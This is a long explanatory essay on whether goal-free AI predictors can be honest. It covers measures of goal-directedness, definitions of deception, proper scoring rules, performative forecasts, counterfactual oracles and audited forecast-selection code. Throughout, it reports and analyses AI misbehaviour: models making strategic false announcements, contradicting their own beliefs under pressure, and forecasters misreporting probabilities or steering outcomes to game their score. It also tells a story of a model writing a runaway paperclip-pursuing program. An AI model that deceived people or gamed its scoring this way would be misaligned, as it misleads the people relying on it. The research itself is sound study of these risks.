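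Human markets show a similar pattern. Lei and colleagues cite evidence that eBay sellers receive 44% more negative feedback before they leave the site, as the olive oil producer with a known closing date would. They also cite an experiment with AI sellers and human buyers, in which deposits reduced cheating and raised honest sellers' profits. But deposits, like guarantees, work less well for credence goods.

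Sellers also have to learn the penalty for lying. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs but can't represent the world correctly. The agent adopts whichever of its mistaken views best fits the results of its own behaviour, and that view may then justify repeating the behaviour. For example, if every view a seller can form of the market understates the risk of getting caught, raising the real risk may not change what the seller does. The analysis covers a single agent rather than a market, but ratings and deposits both rely on sellers being able to recognise the penalty.

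## Can a system without goals optimise, and can it be honest?

In most of these experiments, the models had something to win, such as a sale, a contract or sole use of a food room. A system without goals would have nothing to win, which offers a different hope for honest AI. The obvious objection is that a powerful AI must optimise something, and that whatever it optimises is its goal. If so, a powerful system without goals is a contradiction in terms.

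### Two kinds of optimiser

The blog post *Two senses of “optimizer”* distinguishes two meanings of the word. An optimiser can be a program that solves a mathematical optimisation problem, or something that acts on its surroundings and pushes them in a particular direction, as a person does.

A chess program is a borderline case. It searches millions of continuations and returns the move with the highest evaluation. The evaluation depends only on where the pieces stand, so unnerving the opponent would not raise it. Fitting a curve to data is a clearer case, because the choice of curve doesn't change the data.

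In the comments on the post, a reader objected that the two can't be sharply separated, because a solver runs on a physical computer, has side effects, and can gradually expand in scope. For example, suppose a developer lets many versions of the chess program play against people and keeps whichever wins most. If one version happens to pause in a way that unnerves its opponents, the developer will probably keep that one. Its search still scores only positions, but the selection process now favours behaviour for its effect on people. So the distinction is real, but it depends on what affects the score, and a change in training can erase it.

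Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* instead divides optimisers into those that select and those that control. *Control vs Selection* illustrates control with a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer as it flies, and selection with a device that can teleport you anywhere and back, so that you can try places until you find your target. A selector can still have a goal, although selection sounds safer because a computer can try out options without affecting the world. One example is a program that searches through possible sales pitches for the one most likely to sell.

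*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what its designers or training optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything. An aeroplane wing, for example, has a purpose but no goal.

### Does coherence imply a goal?

A more technical argument for expecting goals is based on consistency. Suppose someone prefers an aisle seat to a window seat, a window seat to a middle seat, and a middle seat to an aisle seat. If they will pay a dollar for each swap to a seat they prefer, three swaps will put them back in their original seat, $3 poorer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the average value of some utility function. If an AI were much cleverer than people, we shouldn't expect to catch it making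 exploitable mistakes, so it should look to us like a utility maximiser. Many people conclude that it would have goals, and that slightly wrong goals could be disastrous.

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, showed that the last step doesn't follow. Take any system at all, and suppose we know which action it would take after every possible history h. Define a utility function

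U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so it maximises U. By this construction, a robot that only twitches is a utility maximiser, and so is an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that even an "agent" that does nothing qualifies. The passenger who paid $3 to go round in a circle maximises a function that values those three swaps in that order.

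Saying that a system maximises some utility function therefore rules out nothing unless we restrict which functions count. One restriction is to allow only functions of the state of the world at a particular time. Shah replies that such functions can't capture everything people care about, and that nothing forces an AI to have one.

The argument shows only that intelligence does not imply having goals. Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and expects that a system with an explicit utility function would usually pursue goals. People may also build goal-directed systems on purpose. A reader of Shah's companion post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, argued that some people will want agents to pursue their own goals, and that the most obvious way for others to compete will be to build agents too.

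The companion post also suggests that attributing a goal to a system amounts to predicting what it will do when circumstances change. For example, two programs might both play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by working out the best move from the rules and the other by looking up every position in a table. They would make the same moves until someone changed the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program would then play the new game well, while the second would keep making lines of three.

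### Measuring goals from behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned a similar idea into a number. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the function helps predict what the system does. For each level of success on the function, they construct the most random behaviour that would achieve it. They then find which of these predicts the actual behaviour best, and compare it with blind guessing. For a single choice among n options, the measure is

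MEG = average of [log(probability the best prediction gave to the actual choice) − log(1/n)].

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing something from avoiding it. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0, as does any system for something it can't affect.

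The measure avoids Shah's construction by leaving out the system's own actions. If we counted them, every system that behaves predictably would get the top score, since it is perfectly directed towards doing what it does. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative. We have to score it on how the text affects the world.

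Even then, the measure can count a side effect as a goal. Suppose a program reports the cheaper of two flights, each equally likely to be the cheaper one, and a traveller always buys the flight it names. The program scores the full 0.69 for getting the traveller onto the cheaper flight, although it only compares fares and takes no account of what anybody buys. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones. Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A contrary traveller, who always buys the flight the program doesn't name, would change how the program's reports influence the world.

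| Traveller | Program that reports the cheaper flight | System with the goal of getting the traveller onto the cheaper flight |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the recommended flight | Names the cheaper flight | Names the cheaper flight |
| Buys the other flight | Names the cheaper flight | Names the dearer flight |

The system with a goal tells the contrary traveller something false for the traveller's benefit. Even a system whose goal is to help people can deceive them, which is the strongest reason for wanting an adviser without a goal.

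Taylor and Bergen's experiment with Matching Pennies included an intervention of this sort. Claude 3 Opus made far fewer false announcements when its message came too late to matter. Its announcements depended on what they could achieve, so in that game, at least, it behaved like a system with a goal.

In a later study, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal that someone gives it. For example, if random choices would produce a tower of blocks 15 cm high and full use of a model's abilities would produce one 18 cm high, the model scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3 if it builds a 17 cm tower. Most of the models they tested, from early 2025 and before, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements of the blocks. A low score means that a model did not fully use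 its abilities towards somebody else's goal, which is not evidence that it lacks goals of its own.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to reach a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its moves off the best route were towards the key. Nobody had given it the goal of collecting keys, so the goal a developer assigns does not fully predict what a model will move towards.

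Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. In their example, a mouse runs down a corridor to some cheese, and its behaviour is consistent with wanting that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. On their view, a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of a system's goals. Testing for honesty may not require such a list, because we can hold the facts fixed, vary the consequences of the answer, and see whether the answer changes. But we can vary only the consequences we think of, and a system could be sensitive to one that nobody tested.

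### Goal agnosticism

The pseudonymous writer porby's *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism" describes a kind of system that might be both very capable and free of goals. To be goal agnostic, a system must meet two conditions. A random sample of its behaviour must have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction, and it must not be possible to accurately describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. Its only preferences are about which output should follow which input.

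Shah's construction could be used to describe any system as caring only about its outputs, so fitting that description would mean little. Porby's second condition therefore instead requires that descriptions in terms of the outside world fail.

To show why the first part is necessary, porby imagines a machine with a switch. At one setting the machine does nothing, and at the other it tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, because what it tries to do depends on the switch, but nobody would call it safe. A language model that predicts text is like a machine with an enormous number of settings, and the user selects one by writing a prompt. Only a tiny fraction of the settings are dangerous, so finding one would take some effort.

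Porby gives a reason to expect training on prediction to produce such systems. Suppose a model learns to predict the moves of a chess player and of an antichess player, who tries to lose pieces. If the model applied a preference for keeping pieces to the antichess games, its predictions would get worse and training would correct it, so it has to apply each preference only under the right conditions. If the training data also includes millions of other authors and programs, there is no preference about the world that they all share. This wouldn't hold for a predictor trained on one person alone, because it could take on that person's preferences.

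Goal agnosticism does not make a system's output honest. If a prompt sets up a conversation with a dishonest car dealer, an accurate predictor continues it with the dealer's lies. Porby accepts that a predictor can play deceptive characters, and that these characters can have goals, but claims that the underlying predictor has no goal that the deception serves and no reason to hide how it works. This might help researchers who examine the predictor's internals, but it doesn't help a customer who sees only the dealer's words.

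### Dangerous answers from a system that wants nothing

The blog post *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that removing an AI system's goals leaves most of the danger in place. In its story, a language model has no wants, memory or plans. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

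If the user ran the program, it might just crash or place too many orders. In the worst case, copies of the model write improved versions of the program until the whole collection is pursuing paperclips by any means available. The model never had this outcome as a goal. It produced the program because it was a good answer to the user's question, and some very good answers to open-ended questions are dangerous.

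Porby replies that a capable model can also work out what the user left unsaid. Someone who wants paperclips doesn't want a runaway program, and a model that understands the request should know this. That is plausible for ordinary users, but it doesn't protect against a user who wants the dangerous answer.

The story also assumes that the model gives an answer far better than anything in its training, which the post calls a coincidence. A system that only predicts text should give a typical answer rather than the best one. But training models to be useful pushes them towards better answers, so the assumption may become more realistic as that training succeeds.

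The same argument applies to lies. Suppose a car dealer asks a goal-free system which sales pitch would be most likely to sell a faulty car. The correct answer may well be a false pitch. If the system gives that answer, it has been honest with the dealer, who supplied the goal and then deceives the buyer.

This system still differs in an important way from one with goals. In the paperclip story, the user can read the program and decide not to run it, and nothing is trying to change the user's mind. An agent that wanted the program to run would have a reason to describe it misleadingly. The absence of goals removes that motive for lying about the answers, but it doesn't make them harmless. It also helps only if someone asks what the program does before running it, and people increasingly let AI agents run code that nobody has read.

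### Honesty as not intending to deceive

Whether such a system would be honest depends on what honesty requires. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues formally defined deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), starting from the idea in philosophy that a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund apply this definition to a small war game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023).

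A country is strong with probability 90% and weak otherwise, and only the country knows which. It either defends its border or retreats, and a rival sees this and decides whether to attack. The rival wants to attack only if the country is weak. The country gets 2 if the rival doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

In equilibrium the country always defends, and the rival attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak country gets 2 by defending, compared with 1 by retreating and suffering an attack. To test for intention, suppose that the rival would never attack anyway. A weak country would then prefer to retreat and get 3. It defends only because this prevents the attack, so it intends to prevent it. The rival acts as though the country were strong and would have acted differently on learning that it was weak, which is what the definition means by a belief. That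 belief is false when the country is weak, and the country doesn't share it, so the country has deceived its rival. (The rival's probabilities are correct throughout, as the adapted fireflies' were. The definition counts acting on a 90% probability as believing.)

If the program that reports the cheapest fare has a list that leaves out the cheap flights, the traveller ends up with a false belief. But the program would have given the same answer whatever the traveller was going to do, so it intended nothing and, on this definition, deceived nobody. The same is true of every system without goals, including a program that prints random fares. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts this definition and confirms that it excludes accidental misleading.

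By this definition, a system without goals therefore cannot deceive, but that doesn't tell the traveller whether to trust the fare. The system may not be honest either. *Honesty and the Truth* (Dougherty, 2024) argues that an honest act requires an intention to express the truth. On that view, a system without intentions is neither honest nor dishonest, like a railway timetable.

One response is to locate intent in a system's design. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats an outcome as intentional if it is the reason the algorithm has its structure. By this definition, we can rightly blame a travel company that deleted the cheap flights to sell more expensive ones, but we can't determine whether the program is honest.

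### Deception without anyone who intends it

Some orchids look and smell like female wasps. Males try to mate with the flowers and carry away pollen. The orchids intend nothing; they look and smell this way because the flowers that fooled the most wasps left the most offspring.

Functional accounts of deception include cases like this. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) draws on the study of animal signals and defines deception only by whether a system's signals lead a receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. An earlier survey with the same title (2023) also doesn't require the system to have a goal of producing false beliefs, though it argues that present systems may well have beliefs and goals.

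The orchid shows why developers could be wrong to trust a system just because it has no goals. Suppose a travel company tests fifty flight-search programs, none of which represents travellers or sales, and keeps the one that earns the most commission. That program may happen to leave cheap flights off its list. Its code would contain only a comparison of fares, but selection has done what a goal would have done, and the program's errors now benefit the company as the orchid's scent benefits the orchid. An honest predictor must therefore not have been selected for its effects, and it must also have no plans.

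Removing the influence entirely can also remove the incentive to report anything. Sahbane and colleagues trained a simulated country in the war game after cutting the link between its behaviour and the rival's decision. It learned the honest policy, because appearing strong no longer achieved anything. In a second game, a sender knows a number that the receiver has to guess. The sender usually gains from a correct guess but occasionally gains more from a particular wrong one. When the researchers cut the link between the sender's report and the receiver's guess, the sender learned nothing, because its only incentive to report the number had been the effect on the receiver.

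Another method kept the link but rejected every policy that met the definition of deception, and the sender learned to report the truth. This required checking every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games. A predictor whose effects don't count therefore needs something else to make it accurate, such as a score for matching the facts.

### Text that is indifferent to the truth

Many critics of language models think the models lack any such connection to the facts. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars from bullshitters. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this to AI in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They argued that a language model produces likely text by the same process whether or not the text is true, so its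 false statements are bullshit, at least in a "soft" sense that needs no intention to mislead. On this view, a model without goals would be the clearest example of a bullshitter.

The argument is a good one against inferring honesty from an absence of motives, but a system that is indifferent to the truth can still be accurate. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, and we trust it because its reading changes when the temperature does. We can likewise ask whether a language model's answer would have been different if the facts had been different. Training on text partly connects the model's answers to the facts, since much of what people write is true. Training on checked answers can strengthen that connection.

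Present models aren't simply indifferent to the truth, either. The models that Ren and colleagues tested under pressure often contradicted their own apparent beliefs, which looks more like lying than bullshit. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed an index of indifference based on the correlation between what a model internally treats as likely and what it claims. A speaker who always states their beliefs scores zero, and so does one who always states the opposite, because a consistent liar isn't indifferent. Liang and colleagues found that training on human ratings made models more indifferent. Such training rewards text for its effect on a reader, so this supports the worry about selection more than the worry about missing goals.

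### Reporting what the system believes

On a second account, closer to the ordinary meaning of honesty, a system is honest if it reports what it believes or considers most probable. We can apply this account only if we know what the system believes.

Ward's behavioural definition doesn't help much here, because a predictor does nothing except state probabilities. If we infer its beliefs from its behaviour, it believes whatever it states and can never be dishonest. Like Shah's utility function, this description fits any behaviour, so it is uninformative. The definition can distinguish honest predictors from dishonest ones only if we can identify a predictor's beliefs separately from its answers.

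Researchers can sometimes infer what a model believes from its internal activity. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to read this activity in their grid-crossing model. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and its goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with the map. But the activity contained more information about the layout and the longer plan before the model reasoned, and more about the next move afterwards. It isn't obvious which of these the model "believed".

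The researchers could also check the map against the real grid. For a question such as whether a new drug is safe, nobody has the equivalent of the grid. Suppose that one part of a network tracks whether drugs are safe, another tracks what most doctors would write about them, and the two nearly always agree. A probe tested on known cases might find either one. Ren and colleagues' repeated neutral questions would expose a model that changes its story under pressure, but not one that repeats a common misconception every time. (Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge.)

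Even when a system's beliefs are known, reporting only the most probable answer can mislead. Suppose a traveller's trip has five flights, each with an independent 80% chance of being on time. "This flight will be on time" is the most probable answer for each, but the chance that all five are on time is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the traveller needs the probabilities.

### Calibrated answers and a fixed target

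A third account therefore requires probabilities that are calibrated and don't depend on the effects of the answers. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the statements it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. We can compare the system's answers with the facts, so we don't have to find a belief inside it.

Calibration alone is a low standard. If 70% of all flights are on time, a program that gives every flight a 70% chance of being on time is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Averages can also hide errors that matter. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 90% to each of 100 claims about fares, all of which are true, and to each of 100 claims about drugs, 80 of which are true. It is calibrated overall, since 180 of the 200 claims are true, but overconfident about the drugs.

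A score that rewards accuracy on each question does better. Let x be 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, and let the penalty for reporting probability q be (q − x)². If the evidence supports a probability of p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty is lowest when q = p. With p at 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30. The calculation doesn't include what a reader will do with the answer. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed building a predictor of roughly this kind.

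The score rewards accuracy only about whatever x stands for, so x has to stand for the right thing. Suppose the cheapest fare is $200, but 30% of travel websites wrongly print $300. A language model that predicts how a web page will continue after "The cheapest fare is" should give "$300" a probability of 30%. That probability is perfectly calibrated as a prediction about web pages, but badly wrong about the fare itself. If the model then samples a continuation from these probabilities, three readers in ten will see the wrong fare, with no sign of doubt. A predictor of facts needs questions with definite answers, such as whether a ticket was on sale for less than $250 at noon on Tuesday, and a way to find the answers that doesn't just repeat what people wrote.

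The calculation above varies q while holding p fixed, so it also requires that the forecast not influence the event. That assumption is reasonable for a forecast of tomorrow's weather, but not for a widely read forecast that a bank is about to fail, because depositors may respond by withdrawing their money.

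## Can a predictor stay honest when its prediction changes the outcome?

Statisticians call the squared penalty (q − x)² the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimises their average penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance of rain. The table compares the Brier score with a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the report and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain).

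| Reported chance of rain | Average plain gap | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the plain gap, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty.

Developers already train language models with proper scoring rules. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used them to train Qwen3-32B on real events, which improved its Brier score by 27%. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting agent on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Those questions had already been resolved, so the agent's reports couldn't affect the answers. The agents in *FutureWorld* (2026) train on live questions and receive their reward when the outcome is known. The theory still applies to them as long as nobody acts on their forecasts.

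(Proper rules give the same incentive in theory but can produce different forecasters in practice. Of the five that *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares, the Brier score produced the model with the best Brier score, and a logarithmic rule produced the best-calibrated one.)

### A bank forecast that depositors read

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a bank will fail, and depositors react so that the bank fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. Researchers call a prediction performative if making it can change reality, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains. A performative forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if it is still correct after people react to it. Here that requires p = 0.2 + 0.6p, so the only self-consistent forecast is 50%.

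The expected penalty is still the squared error plus a term for the event's unpredictability, which is highest when the event has a 50% chance of happening. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a forecaster who can influence the event can lower the unpredictability term as well as the error.

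| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only honest forecast has the highest expected penalty of any forecast, 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that an unskilled forecaster gets the same penalty by answering 50% to every question. The honest forecaster therefore scores no better for having worked out how depositors will react.

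A forecaster with the lowest expected penalty misreports the chance of failure, publishing 0% when the chance is 20% or 100% when it is 80%. It also moves the bank away from an even chance of failure to make the result more predictable. The Brier score is the same whether this steering saves the bank or ruins it.

This can happen without any part of the system intending it. Suppose a company tests two programs on 100 independent banks of this kind. One program always publishes 50% and the other always publishes 0%. The second gets the lower total penalty about 87% of the time, so the company will probably keep it. The same kind of selection favoured the flight-search program whose results were missing cheap flights.

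People adapt to predictions about themselves. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people made the same kind of choice in five rounds and learned after each round what an AI had predicted they would do. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which would have looked like an improvement in the AI to anyone who saw only the results, but its way of predicting never changed.

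### Why honest forecasts rarely score best

Honesty usually isn't the best policy for a predictor, even when people react less strongly than the bank's depositors. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the only self-consistent forecast scores worse than some other report, even if the forecast has only a dampened influence on the outcome. It also proves that if the relationship between forecasts and outcomes is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, the chance that an honest forecast short of complete certainty scores best is zero.

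To see why, suppose a second bank fails with probability 0.24 + 0.2p, where p is the published forecast. The honest forecast is 30%. Publishing 29% adds only 0.00006 to the expected penalty for inaccuracy, because the error is small and the rule squares it. But it also makes the bank slightly safer and its outcome more predictable, which lowers the expected penalty by 0.0008. The forecaster minimises the expected penalty by publishing about 23%, which makes the actual chance of failure about 29%.

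For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error is at most half the strength of the influence, or 10 percentage points for the second bank. In their simulations of 948 cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring reports were off by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and actual probabilities.

A different proper rule can make the error on a yes-or-no question as small as we like, but only by making the rewards for accuracy extremely uneven. A human expert might gain millions of dollars from accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents from accuracy near one-half. An AI model trained under such a rule might learn very little about the probabilities where accuracy is barely rewarded. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are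 three or more possible outcomes (the bank might survive, fail or merge with another).

The forecast also depends on how developers use the score. Suppose a program starts by publishing 0% for many banks like the first one. 20% of them fail, so it raises its forecast to 20%. Then 32% fail, so it moves to 32%, then to 39%, and eventually settles at 50%. At each step, it fits the outcomes so far and ignores how the new forecast will change later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to honest forecasts. The same Brier score therefore favours 50% when training treats the outcomes as given, and 0% or 100% when selection depends on the penalties that forecasts receive.

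The second kind of selection may be hard to keep out. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways it could return. A model might learn to search for the report with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical events might behave differently once it can influence the outcome. Economic competition could also bring it back, since customers who compare track records will prefer the forecaster whose predictions come true, including any that came true because people believed them.

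### Forecasts for each possible decision

Some questions have no honest forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid surge is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the surge, and without it the surge always comes. Any forecast above 50% is therefore too high, and any other forecast is too low.

The forecaster can avoid this by making a separate forecast for each decision, such as that a surge is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both forecasts are true whatever the government reads. But the forecaster has a new temptation to be dishonest when the forecasts determine which decision someone makes.

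Suppose a regulator can try one of two plans to rescue a bank. Plan A works half the time and plan B a quarter of the time. If the predictor is honest, the regulator chooses A, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the predictor claims that A works only 20% of the time, the regulator chooses B, and the penalty falls to 0.19 because B's failure is easier to predict. Nobody ever tries A, so the lie goes unpunished. (The figures are from an example by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which both Hudson and Boeken and colleagues adapt.)

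Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and score each one by its rival's penalty minus its own. The regulator takes the more favourable forecast for each plan and chooses the plan that looks best. Suppose both predictors forecast that A works 20% of the time. If one of them switches to the true figure of 50%, the regulator chooses A. The honest predictor's expected penalty is then 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so it gains 0.09 by reporting the true figure. Neither predictor would gain by steering the regulator towards B, because B's predictability lowers both penalties equally.

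Hudson proved that in every equilibrium of this game, the regulator chooses the best plan and both predictors are honest about that plan. They have no reason to lie about the other plans, but they may have no reason to be honest about them either. Hudson also proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those that make one predictor's gain exactly the other's loss guarantee this result, so ordinary competition between forecasting companies can't be expected to produce it by accident.

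The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities, whereas real ones would have different information and make different mistakes. It also assumes that the regulator sticks to the decision rule when the forecasts disagree, and describes the plans in enough detail. If "plan A" leaves open how much money to lend, the forecasts can still influence the amount.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Predictors trained alone became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took but less accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Predictors trained against a copy of themselves had neither problem. This supports the theory, but only in a world where the researchers knew every true probability.

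Boeken and colleagues propose two other remedies. The first rewards the predictor according to how well the decision turns out for the person making it. This gives the predictor a stake in the outcome, which the designers of a goal-free system wanted to avoid. The second estimates the event's unpredictability and subtracts it from the penalty, so that only the error counts. The predictor then gains nothing by steering the outcome, but the estimate requires at least two outcomes that followed the same forecast, which aren't available for a one-off event such as the failure of a country's largest bank.

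### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to remove the influence from the score altogether. (An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions.) Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. The oracle writes down its answer, and a random draw then decides whether anyone will see it.
2. Usually people do see it. The oracle shuts down first and gets a reward of zero, whatever the answer was.
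3. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic checker waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.

The oracle's reward depends on its answer only when nobody reads the answer, and an unread answer can't influence depositors. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the probability the event would have if nobody read its answer. This holds even if the oracle is a cunning agent with goals, provided it can't tamper with the checker.

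The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, while people want to know what will happen after they read it. Suppose the first bank would fail with probability 30% if no forecast appeared. The oracle reports 30%, people read it, and the chance of failure becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 38%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap in an experiment with 26 fictional companies. A company that would have made a profit of 6 without a forecast made 7.8 after investors read a forecast of 6. The oracle's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones.

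Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the answer already knows its premise is false. This objection is weaker for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, people who ask about future risks want to use the prediction to stop it from coming true. A regulator may well want to know how likely the bank is to fail if nobody hears a warning.

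Hiding answers also has practical drawbacks. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. People have to do without those answers, and they can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first might then be predicting a world shaped by the second one's answer. The checker must also be able to find out what happened. For example, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors sometimes give the treatment without having seen its answer.

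### Who picks the forecast?

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that predicts how forecasts affect outcomes but is not rewarded for those effects. It treats a published forecast as an intervention, an outside action whose effects it can work out. When asked how likely the bank is to fail if someone publishes 30%, it should answer 38%. This question has a definite answer for every number that might be published, so the predictor itself never has to find a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct once published.

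Ordinary computer code around the predictor then decides what to publish. It searches for a number that would still match the predictor's estimate after publication, which is 50% for the first bank. If there is no such number, it can publish the closest one. The bank's later outcome is never used as a reward in the same training run, and developers may not use it to choose between versions of the predictor. They may add it to the data for a later run, as one more fact to explain. This is part of a broader rule that training must not favour a predictor for its effects on the world.

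The difficult case is when a question has several honest answers. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run are all self-consistent. A forecaster chosen for its Brier score would give none of these. It would announce that a run is certain, because that has the lowest expected penalty by their formula, and the announcement would make the chance of a run about 95%. The method of repeatedly fitting the outcomes would settle at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. An arbitrary starting value would then decide how likely a run was, without anyone having chosen it.

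An honest predictor that can choose freely among such answers could have a great deal of power. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% that it will go up becomes the actual probability. A predictor could bring the number to a target and keep it nearby by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below the target and 25% whenever it is above, without publishing a false probability.

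Bengio and colleagues therefore require the surrounding code to choose the forecast by explicit rules that people have audited, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank with three answers, that presumably means publishing 10%. A choice is still being made, but now the code makes it. Because the code selects forecasts for their effect on the world, the system as a whole has a goal, in the sense used here, even if the predictor inside it does not.

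Moving the choice into code is still worthwhile, because an auditor can read the rule and a bank's customers can object to it, while nobody can yet read a preference reliably from a neural network's parameters. But the code relies on the predictor to estimate harm and to identify which forecasts are self-consistent. A predictor with a hidden preference for the 90% forecast could exaggerate the harm of the 10% one, and the code would then apply its rule to the wrong figures. An audit of the rule wouldn't detect this, so the arrangement works only if the predictor is already honest.

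Heitzig wants the system to have no choice about what it forecasts. His oracle reports a range instead of a single number, using a mathematical rule that its designers set in advance. Roughly, the range is the smallest one that stays correct however a reader narrows it down. In simple cases, it runs from the probability if no forecast is published to the self-consistent forecast that someone would reach by starting there and repeatedly publishing and correcting the forecast. For the first bank, the oracle would report 30% to 50%.

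If the bank with three honest forecasts would have a 30% chance of a run without any forecast, the oracle would report 10% to 30%, and readers would not learn that a forecast of 90% could also have come true. Heitzig's second version includes every self-consistent forecast, but it would report 10% to 90%, which is of little use to a depositor. The designers still have to choose between the two versions, but they can choose before they know which banks will be affected.

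## How would an honest predictor without goals be specified?

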